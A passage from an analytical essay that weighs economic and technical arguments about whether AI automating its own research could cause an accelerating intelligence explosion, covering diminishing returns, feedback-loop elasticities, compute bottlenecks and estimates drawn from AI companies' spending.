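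The gap is between steps 3 and 4. A machine that can design a better successor may not design a much better one, or do it quickly. Suppose the first successor is 10 percent better than the original, the second is 5 percent better than the first, the third 2.5 percent better than the second, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good expected, but none is more than about 21 percent better than the original. Or each successor could be 10 percent better than the last but take twice as long to design, or have to wait for a new chip factory.

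A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy suggests that designing machines may be like chess, where returns diminish. If a machine's rate of improvement rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence grows only slightly faster than linearly. Between day 1,000 and day 10,000, it would rise about 13-fold.

### Thorstad's objection and the replies

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants that machines may come close to human intelligence but doubts that their progress would keep speeding up. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but keeping up that pace took about 18 times as much research effort at the end of that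 period as at the start. Machines may be better at research than people, but they will still be left with the harder problems.

Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If AI can speed up only nine-tenths of a process, the whole process can become at most ten times faster, as in Amdahl's law. And a burst of acceleration doesn't show that acceleration will last. World population grew rapidly for much of the twentieth century, and a model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. But growth slowed, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

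Self-improving AI can accelerate even as improvements get harder to find, because each improvement can increase the number of AI researchers looking for the next one. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes this case. It estimates that about every six months, better software halves the compute needed to run a model of a given ability. Once AI can do all of the research, each halving would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Progress then speeds up if the larger workforce makes the next improvement faster than the smaller one made the last.

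The share of work that AI can't speed up may also shrink. If AI learns to do half of the remaining tenth, the limit on the overall speedup rises from 10 times to 20. Thorstad's warning about short bursts is harder to answer, because any current evidence covers only the first few rounds of a process that would have to continue for many.

### The research equation

Both sides of this dispute fit into one equation, a version of a growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995:

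rate of progress = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the current level of technology, here algorithmic efficiency. The rate of progress is how much A rises in a given time, such as a month. F is research effort. The constant θ (theta) sets the overall speed and depends on the units.

The exponent λ (lambda) is the elasticity of progress with respect to research effort. It is usually between 0 and 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.8, doubling the effort increases monthly progress by about 74 percent. AI could have the same problem. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts increasing repetition as companies add agents and compute.

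The exponent φ (phi) measures how past progress affects new progress. Earlier discoveries can help by providing better tools, but they also use up the easy ideas. If φ is 0.4 and research effort is constant, doubling A raises monthly progress by 32 percent. Monthly progress would have to double to keep percentage growth steady, so the growth rate falls by about a third. Cunningham and colleagues report that φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady growth in those industries takes ever more research.

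When AI does the research, better algorithms produce better AI, which adds to F, whereas a better algorithm doesn't create more human researchers.

### Adding up the loops

Cunningham and colleagues turn this into a general test. They multiply the elasticities along each feedback loop, then add the results for all the loops. If the total is more than 1, progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs such as chips or human researchers.

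Suppose that φ is 0.4 and λ is 0.8. One loop runs directly from past discoveries to new ones, and its strength is φ, or 0.4. A second loop runs through AI. Suppose that 1 percent more efficiency makes AI 2 percent more capable, and that each percent of capability adds 0.25 percent to research effort. Each percent of effort adds λ, or 0.8 percent, to progress, so this loop's strength is 2 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.4. The two loops' total strength is 0.8. If each percent of capability added 0.5 percent to research effort instead, the AI loop's strength would be 0.8 and the total would be 1.2.

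At a total of 0.8, doubling efficiency raises monthly progress by only 74 percent, so the growth rate falls by 13 percent. At a total of 1.2, monthly progress rises by 130 percent, so the growth rate rises by 15 percent. These changes compound with each doubling. The table shows the effect when the first doubling takes a year.

| Total elasticity | 1st doubling | 2nd doubling | 6th doubling | 11th doubling | Time for the first ten |
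|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 13.8 months | 24 months | 48 months | 20 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.4 months | 6 months | 3 months | 5.8 years |

If the total stayed at 1.2, the doublings would shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 7.7 years. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this can happen only if the time for each trip around the loop shrinks rapidly toward zero. If each new model takes at least a few days to build, growth can still be faster than exponential, but capability never becomes infinite.

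Good's argument therefore needs the additional premise that the total is above 1. Even if AI did all AI research, progress could slow down. Feedback loops are also common in other technologies. For example, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that better chips power better tools for designing chips. Yet chip research still needed more and more people.

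Even if the total is below 1 and the feedback is weak, growth in staff and chips can keep progress fast. Leading AI companies have been doubling or tripling their staff each year, and the world's stock of AI chips has more than tripled each year.

The total can also differ between one company and the industry. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), organizations that share their improvements can accelerate together even if none of them could accelerate alone.

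### How a bottleneck ends an acceleration

A bottleneck lowers one of the elasticities as the loop runs. If research still needs people's judgment, for example, more capable AI might add a lot to research effort at first and much less once people can't keep up. So the total can start above 1 and later fall below it.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which training a model involves two processes and AI can improve only one. If the process AI can improve uses 80 percent of the compute at first, making it 1 percent more efficient raises overall efficiency by 0.8 percent. Once AI has made it 16 times as efficient, it uses only a fifth of the compute, and another 1 percent gain raises overall efficiency by 0.2 percent.

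If the loop through AI started with a strength of 1, its strength is now 0.25. With a direct loop of 0.4, the total strength has dropped from 1.4 to 0.65, so progress is slowing down even on the process that AI can improve. Overall efficiency has risen fourfold and cannot rise more than fivefold unless AI also learns to improve the other process.

An improvement can also have its own limit. If code runs at 50 percent of a chip's maximum speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

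AI could also accelerate in only some abilities. The self-improvement loop needs AI to improve at finding better algorithms, but not at managing a hospital or running a factory. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate first at tasks a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, than at all useful work at once.

In a research note for METR, two of the paper's authors list several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fizzle out, including shortages of data and compute. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

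### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimate the loop's current strength, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so each doubling of effort has produced one doubling of efficiency. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. To sustain the loop, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort again, or raise it by roughly 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

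The real gain per point appears to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI gave Anthropic's staff no benefit in early 2025, the fourfold productivity gain they later estimated comes to about 9 percent per point. Even this is probably too high, because the answers from OpenAI's researchers described earlier imply that agents make people about 1.7 times as productive, or about 3 percent per point.

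The gain per point could have risen recently, though, and an average over all 16 points wouldn't show it. If AI made people 1.5 times as productive after the first eight points and four times as productive after all sixteen, each of the last eight points raised productivity by about 13 percent on average. Cunningham and colleagues report ample evidence that the gain per point has been increasing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

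The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that efficiency rises tenfold a year when all kinds of software progress are counted. If that is right and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and a gain of 9 percent per point would be enough. If efficiency rises only 2.5-fold a year, as another study found for pre-training the largest models, the threshold is about 18 percent. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft in their note for METR.

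But the result does not depend on the scale used to measure capability. If each point on the index represented twice as large an improvement, both the threshold and the measured gain would roughly double. This partly answers Thorstad, who asks what it could mean for a machine to become millions of times more intelligent. To apply the test, researchers only need to know how much a better model adds to research and how much research it takes to build the next one.

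### Loops through the wider economy

We have so far assumed a fixed amount of compute. In practice, better AI also brings in money that can pay for more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) include this economic loop in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* and let progress in one field of research help others. AI might improve chip design, for example, and better chips would then run more AI. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

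In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an article about their paper, Davidson and colleagues calculate that AI would need to take over only 13 percent of tasks in every sector of the economy for growth to become explosive. At 8 percent, long-run growth would merely double.

Automating a task in chip research moves the economy about ten times as far toward explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, because chip research has had unusually mild diminishing returns. Thorstad's example is consistent with this, even though the necessary research effort rose 18-fold, because transistor counts doubled about 21 times over the same period. Each doubling therefore took only about 14 percent more effort than the one before. If every doubling of chip performance had also doubled the number of AI chip researchers, progress would have accelerated.

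In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. When the feedback loops are only slightly stronger than infinite growth requires, reaching it could take many decades.

The 13 percent threshold and the six-year simulation are both based on the assumption that no task can hold back the rest (an elasticity of substitution of 1). If tasks are complements, the ones that only people can do become the bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, but find that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

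For AI research, the earlier formula for the ceiling shows how quickly AI would have to take over new tasks. In the example where AI can do 80 percent of the tasks and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, the ceiling is 25 times what people would produce alone. To double it, AI must learn enough new tasks to cut the share that only humans can do from 20 percent to about 14 percent. That share must fall to 10 percent for the next doubling and to about 7 percent for the one after. If the elasticity is close to 0, the share has to halve each time, from 20 percent to 10 and then 5. For the ceiling to keep doubling, AI must keep automating more of the remaining tasks, but it never has to take over all of them.

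### Efficiency and capability

That formula comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which separates two kinds of progress that most models combine. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI can do on those tasks with a given amount of compute. Standard models assume that enough weak researchers can match one strong researcher. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

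An intelligence explosion needs progress in both AI efficiency and AI capability. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster and faster, but the tasks that only people can do limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI work must be spread over more and more tasks.

Tadepalli calculates a return for each kind of progress, and both returns have to be above 1 for AI progress to accelerate. The return to efficiency is how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. In recent years, AI's efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the number of researchers about 2.4-fold. This gives a return of 1.07, just above the threshold.

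The return to capability measures how quickly automation raises the ceiling on research. Tadepalli estimates it from METR's time horizons, assuming that AI can do every task up to a certain length. Based on how long METR's test tasks take people, each doubling of the time horizon would automate about 60 percent of the remaining human-only work. The calculation counts only the growth in time horizons that came from better software, which is slightly less than half of the total. The return is still 3.45, well above 1.

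Both estimates are very uncertain. The plausible range is 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability, which is why only about half of the simulations kept accelerating. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of simulations. An explosion occurred in 85 percent of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress, but in none of those in the slowest fifth. Better data on efficiency would therefore help more than better data on anything else in the model.

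I would trust the capability estimate less than its high value suggests. It relies on 96 benchmark tasks, and benchmarks include little of the open-ended work that AI still does badly. Naam's comparison, described earlier, suggested that benchmark time horizons are much too long. The estimate depends only on how quickly the horizons grow, so their length alone would not change it. But if horizons grow more slowly on real research than on benchmarks, the return to capability is lower. The model also leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for training or experiments stops the acceleration.

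Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much improvements in AI have added to research so far, while people still did much of the work, and found a gain of 9 percent per point against a threshold of 15. Tadepalli estimated whether progress would eventually accelerate if AI kept taking over tasks at the recent pace, and found a return of 1.07. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the loop could be too weak now and become strong enough later.

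### What forecasters conclude

Naam, using the model of Cunningham and colleagues, considers the loop five to ten times too weak. In that model, a gain of 9 percent per point would make the loop less than two times too weak, while the 3 percent implied by OpenAI's survey would make it about five times too weak. Naam argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that maintaining the current pace takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

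In September 2026, Naam also saw no sign of runaway acceleration. METR later estimated a rough doubling at Anthropic, which weakens this argument but doesn't refute it, because a one-time speedup may not sustain itself. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. In a 2024 study of how quickly research gets harder, he and two colleagues found that each doubling of research effort on computer chess brought only about 0.83 doublings of efficiency. If AI research has the same return, progress would slow even with full automation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists higher estimates for other fields, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.9 for language models, but with wide ranges.

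Forethought concludes from data like these that AI software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown. If so, fully automated research would accelerate. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would produce more than three years of progress, at the current pace, in one year. These forecasts assume that AIs doing research would face roughly the same diminishing returns as human researchers have.

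Dwarkesh Patel's forecast of rapid progress relies more on AI's recent success in mathematics than on growth models. That success is good evidence that AI can greatly increase research effort on problems with checkable answers. It is weaker evidence about φ, because AI research may get harder faster than mathematics does.

Other forecasts cover different events. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a group of experts in August 2025 gave a median 20 percent chance that effective compute (compute combined with algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. A group of forecasters with strong records gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 percent chance that AI would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Clark and Naam could both be right, because AI might build its own successors while each one takes longer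 to build than the last.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement mainly to a lack of strong evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to provide some by publishing how quickly their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. A company could also test the 15 percent threshold directly by giving a newer model to randomly chosen research teams and comparing their results with those of teams still using the old one.

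## Could a shortage of computing power stop the acceleration?

Testing a new way to train AI requires training a model with it, which takes chips. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no additional chips, they would soon be using every chip for experiments, and further ideas would have to wait. The researchers could design better experiments and stop the useless ones early, but only up to a point. After that, progress would slow, because ideas get harder to find and each discovery would need more experiments than the last.

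A million AI researchers is a plausible number. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute for running models could generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. Models use roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. If AI matched expert researchers and needed no more computing power to run than today's models, OpenAI could therefore have the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Leading companies now employ thousands of human researchers.

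AI systems that do research also need chips to run, which leaves fewer for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 report from OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

### How low could the ceiling be?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, put the objection into numbers with the CES function described earlier. The two inputs are compute, which stays fixed, and research labor, which AI can increase. The output is the speed of software progress, with today's speed set to 1. Davidson gives both inputs equal weight and calculates the maximum speed for different values of ρ. The same formula also gives the speeds along the way:

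| ρ | σ | Speed with 10 times the labor | With 1,000 times | With 100,000 times | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 2.9 | 13 | 34 | 102 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | None |

According to Davidson, economists' estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, so the maximum speed would be between 2 and 100 times today's. One well-known paper, *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021), used data on individual plants to estimate how easily US manufacturing as a whole can replace labor with machines, including both changes within plants and shifts of production between them. It put σ between 0.5 and 0.7, which corresponds to a maximum speed between 2 and 5 times today's.

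Researchers at Epoch AI applied the figure of 0.7, from an earlier version of that study, to AI research. They knew of no good estimate for AI research, and thought that the many complements elsewhere in the economy should inform a guess. They concluded that acceleration from software alone would fade before efficiency had improved tenfold. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* similarly warns that simple growth models attribute all progress to thinking, although experiments probably matter a lot too, and better software may not greatly reduce the resources they require.

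The maximum speeds also depend on the assumption of equal weights. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, the weight on compute should match compute's share of that budget. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* puts this share at about two-thirds. With that weight, the maximum speeds for the four negative values of ρ fall from 2, 6, 32 and 102 to about 1.5, 2.8, 7.6 and 15. This correction supports the skeptics' case, and it affects the maximum speeds as much as a fairly large change in ρ would.

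### Davidson's replies

Davidson doubts that estimates from factories apply to AI research. These estimates usually come from cases where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold. This is a good reason to distrust the table, but the true maximum could be either lower or higher.

Production methods also adapt over time, which weakens bottlenecks. In factories this can take years, but Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AIs could reorganize research in days or weeks. In principle, they could also do an experiment's arithmetic by reasoning through it instead of running the experiment, though Davidson admits that this isn't practical. It would take far more compute than running the experiment, because AIs use chips to think. Reorganizing research may also require experiments to test new methods, and these would face the same shortage of chips.

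The factory estimates measure the effect of more workers, but AI researchers could also be smarter and faster. In a survey Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. With ρ at −0.4, even an unlimited number of ordinary researchers could not produce a sixfold speedup. Eight guesses are weak evidence, though, and there may be a limit to how much intelligence helps. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies. One argued that people are already good at choosing experiments and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could get.

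Better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Both inputs then grow, so the ceiling in the table no longer applies.

A skeptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs matter, and that better algorithms do not let developers run more of them. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments developers could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips. Algorithmic progress did not slow as a result. But that progress may have depended on larger training runs. Chan and colleagues point out that the transformer, the design behind most language models, brings much larger gains when developers train with a lot of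 compute than when they use little. If training runs stopped growing, researchers might find fewer such improvements.

Davidson also considers the low maximum speeds implausible in themselves, finding it hard to believe that trillions of superintelligent researchers could not make software progress even ten times faster. The interviews in Forethought's other study provide a rough check. In March 2024, the five researchers imagined a company with 30 AI copies of each employee, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person, while compute kept growing at its usual rate. Most named the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint. They guessed that progress would be 2 to 20 times faster.

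Their range is consistent with almost any view of the maximum speed. If ρ is −1, the formula with equal weights gives a speed of 2 with 900 times the labor, and the maximum is also 2. If ρ is about −0.07, the same increase in labor gives a speed of 20, and the maximum is about 20,000.

Davidson's last reply is that there are several ways to improve AI, and it's enough for one of them to avoid the bottleneck. Researchers might learn enough from small experiments, build better software around existing models, or have AI generate better training data. One interviewee said that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) uses little compute and depends more on talented people. The objection is harder to defend if it has to hold for every method. But a method that needs little compute can still run out of improvements early, so a company might have to return to experiments that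 use a lot of compute after a year or two.

### Davidson's 10 to 40 percent

Davidson concludes that ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and gives a 10 to 40 percent chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks. This means effective training compute increasing at least 100,000-fold in less than a year through better software alone.

One estimate Cunningham and colleagues use is that efficiency now triples each year. At that rate, a 100,000-fold increase would take a little over ten years, so achieving it in one year would require software progress to average more than ten times today's speed. This is impossible if the maximum is six times today's speed. If ρ is −0.2, the company would need about 1,000 times as much labor to reach the required speed, and more as ideas got harder to find.

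Judging by the table, the exact value of ρ between −0.2 and 0 matters sooner than Davidson expects. Davidson expects it to make little difference until labor has grown about 100,000-fold, but with only 1,000 times the labor, software progresses 10 times as fast as today if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times as fast if ρ is 0.

An acceleration could also be dangerous without meeting Davidson's definition. For example, five years of software progress in one year would not meet it.

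### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research directly. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each, they estimated the company's number of employees, their wages, the price of compute and the amount used for research.

Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. A company that can easily replace researchers with compute should respond by using much more compute per researcher. A company that needs the two in fixed proportions should not respond at all. Whitfill and Wu measured the response with this equation:

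ln(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

Here σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute. The estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for guesswork in the data. If this estimate is right, compute and labor are strong substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not stop an explosion.

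But researchers may need experiments close to the size of the company's largest models. Each useful experiment then gets more expensive as those models grow. Whitfill and Wu measured the number of such experiments by dividing research compute by training compute, which adds another term to the equation:

ln(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + (1 − σ) × ln(training compute)

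With this change, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, researchers and large experiments are needed in fixed proportions, like the frames and wheels of a bicycle, and adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

The results differ because the price of compute fell relative to wages while the price of a large experiment rose. In both cases, wages made up a shrinking share of research spending. Buyers who spend a larger share of their budget on something as it gets cheaper are probably using it to replace something else, but if they do so as its price rises, they probably can't do without it.

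Whitfill and Wu also worked out when an explosion would follow if AI could fully replace human researchers and compute stayed fixed. They define an explosion as growth in algorithm quality that speeds up without limit. The conditions use φ and λ from the research equation in the previous section, and γ, the weight on compute. The last column uses the earlier example values of φ = 0.4 and λ = 0.8, with γ = 0.5.

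| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.2, explosion |
| σ equal to 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | 0.8, no explosion |
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.4, no explosion |

When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so progress can keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next one sufficiently easier. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible because it would mean a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without help from AI.

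Even with σ equal to 1, where there is no ceiling on what labor can add, fixed compute makes an explosion much less likely. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calculates that if compute has a weight of two-thirds, fixing it divides the return to research by three. This would lower the estimate for language models from 1.9 to about 0.6, well below the threshold of 1. Davidson, however, thinks the returns would be comfortably high enough in this case. Chan and colleagues note that most estimates of the return leave out improvements made after pre-training, so the true figure could be higher.

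A value of σ below 1 doesn't rule out a large but temporary acceleration. In Davidson's table, a σ of 0.87 allows software to progress up to about 100 times as fast as today. The condition φ > 1 applies only if better algorithms don't reduce the compute each experiment needs. If doubling efficiency doubled both the number of AI researchers and the number of useful experiments, research effort would double whatever the value of σ. An explosion would then require only φ + λ > 1, which the example satisfies. So the amount of compute that future experiments need could matter more than how easily labor replaces compute.

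### How reliable are these estimates?

When Whitfill and Wu repeated their analysis in several ways, the model with large experiments always gave a σ close to zero or negative. The model with raw compute usually gave a σ well above 1, but it gave 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. That estimate is close enough to 1 that the true σ could be above or below 1, so the finding that compute and labor are substitutes is not very secure.

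The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had only one news report, according to which OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They assumed that this ratio held for every company in every year. This implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, even though that number was supposed to be one of the two inputs they were studying.

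This is a serious problem for the estimate near zero. If research compute is always a third of training compute, then training compute appears on both sides of the second equation. The estimate of σ then depends only on how the number of employees changed with prices, and uses no data on how much the companies experimented. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed a lot.

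Later evidence suggests that a third is also far too low for the ratio of compute used in experiments to compute used in final training runs. An earlier estimate was that final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) adds two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, which had to disclose their spending before selling shares to the public. Their final runs took 12.3 and 22.6 percent in roughly the following year. Across the three companies, the rest of the compute therefore cost between three and nine times as much as the final runs.

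The news report may have used a broader definition of training that included models the company never released. And if the ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the estimates of σ would not change. The estimates depend on whether the ratio rose or fell over time, which Denain and Wu's data cannot show because they cover only about one year for each company.

Whitfill and Wu offer one reason to prefer the model with large experiments. If raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed σ, but it changed σ enormously. This is weak evidence for the model, though, because the assumption about research compute could have caused much of that change.

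### Can small experiments replace large ones?

Suppose a company has enough spare compute for five full-size training runs. It could instead run 5,000 experiments at a thousandth of the size. If these reliably show what will work at full size, a large number of AI researchers would have plenty of tests to run. If only experiments at a tenth of full size are reliable, the company could run just 50, and most of the researchers would have to wait.

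AI could also make smaller experiments reliable. Whitfill and Wu show that the ability to learn from smaller experiments doesn't affect their conditions if it stays constant. But if AI researchers kept getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, the same chips could run a growing number of useful experiments. The dispute about compute therefore depends heavily on whether small experiments can predict large ones.

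Small experiments can already answer some questions about large models. Hoffmann and colleagues, for example, designed Chinchilla with a formula they had fitted to hundreds of mostly smaller models. But a formula like this predicts how a familiar method will perform with more parameters and data. A new method may improve at a different rate, so the method that performs best in a small test may not be the best at full size.

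Experiments on small models may miss methods that work only on larger ones. One of Forethought's interviewees suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, even though it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. A company that had tested it only on the smaller models might have abandoned one of the methods behind ChatGPT.

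Cunningham and colleagues cite broader evidence of the same problem. The study that found pre-training efficiency rising 2.5-fold a year for the largest models found it rising only 1.5-fold a year for small ones. Over five years, those rates would compound to about 98-fold for the largest models and 8-fold for the small ones. Someone who ran only small experiments would have missed most of the benefit.

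Some of the limited evidence from 2026 also suggests that large tests still matter. The AI agents that did well on Anthropic's safety problem in April, described earlier, found a method that did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. Smaller companies can copy the leaders' ideas, but Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. It also argues that borrowed ideas probably could not make up for a tenfold difference in compute. But these companies may be experimenting to find their own ideas, so their spending does not show how much testing a borrowed idea needs.

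Small experiments have become much easier to run. In the 2024 interviews, researchers said that the main obstacle to running a small experiment was usually the time needed to write the code. AI now does much of that work, which fits with OpenAI's record number of experiments per researcher in August 2026. This is a large gain if small experiments are informative. Otherwise, companies may end up with many promising ideas and too few chips to find out which ones work.

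Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, reviewed the question in September 2026 and called the evidence mixed. They are unsure whether experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If so, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves this bottleneck out of its model, so the roughly even odds of acceleration in its simulations are probably too high if experiments are a serious constraint.

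### What if companies keep buying chips?

Compute is growing quickly, though the objection assumes that it stays fixed. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. In Davidson's model, the maximum speed is proportional to compute. If experimental compute tripled each year, a maximum of about 6 times today's speed would rise to 17 times after one year and 51 times after two.

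This would depend on a continuing supply of new chips, so it would not be an explosion from software alone, but it would still allow very fast progress. However, companies can't run more large experiments if their training runs grow as fast as their stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which is faster than the recent growth in the world's stock of AI chips.

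Compute may also grow more slowly in the future. Cunningham and colleagues mention limits on electricity and capital, and report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. Epoch AI expects training runs to stop getting longer around 2027. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so developers would need more chips for each run to keep training compute growing as fast. That could leave fewer chips for experiments.

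### Measurements that could decide it

An AI company could test this most directly by giving its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues call this expensive and suggest two cheaper alternatives. The company could vary the amount of AI labor instead of human labor, or it could ask managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

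Even if the managers answer accurately, doubling is too small a change to reveal much about a ceiling, as the earlier CES table showed. With 100 times the labor and equal weights, research would go about 2 times as fast if ρ is −1 and 10 times as fast if ρ is 0. A company could hardly give a team 100 times as many human researchers, but it could give one team 100 times as many AI agents as another while holding both teams' experimental compute fixed. The agents would have to be good enough to do the whole job, or the test would measure their weaknesses instead of the effect of the chip shortage.

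A second experiment could test how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. Researchers would test many proposed improvements at several sizes and check whether the small and large tests favored the same improvements. They would repeat this as the company's largest models grew, to see whether the smallest reliable experiment had to grow too. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* recommends scaling experiments of this kind, but notes that testing an idea at the size of the largest models takes as much compute as a full training run. Only a few companies could afford even one such test.

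## Could time, coordination or data be the limit instead?

More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but some experiments can't start until earlier ones finish. Suppose a project needs twenty experiments, each takes three days, and each result determines what to test next. The project takes sixty days no matter how many AI agents the company has.

Faster thinking saves time only between experiments. Suppose a project needs 20 experiments, run one after another, and each takes three days. If people need two days to interpret each result and prepare the next test, the project takes 100 days. AI agents that do this almost instantly would finish in about 60 days, roughly 1.7 times as fast, and even faster agents would save almost nothing more. Agents with better judgment could shorten the project further. If they needed only ten experiments to reach the same result, it would take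 30 days.

A company with plenty of chips can also start experiments before it knows which ones it will need. Suppose each result could lead to any of four next experiments. If the company runs all four alongside the first one, it covers two steps every three days and finishes in 30 days, but runs 50 experiments instead of 20. Covering five steps at a time would take 12 days and 1,364 experiments. Covering all twenty at once would take about 367 billion experiments.

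### How long training runs slow each generation

Training a model is also a chain of dependent steps, because each adjustment to the parameters starts from the values the last one left. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that more compute lets a company run more of these chains side by side. Finishing each chain sooner, however, takes better technology, such as faster chips.

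Leading training runs can take three months or more. Epoch AI finds that their length has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but that runs longer than about nine months make little sense, because a developer would get a better model by starting later with better methods. If algorithms and chips together improve at a continuous rate g per year, the longest worthwhile run lasts 1/g years. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold for the same price, which makes g about 1.4 and the longest worthwhile run 8.6 months. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the formula would give about one month, so rapid progress would push companies toward shorter runs.

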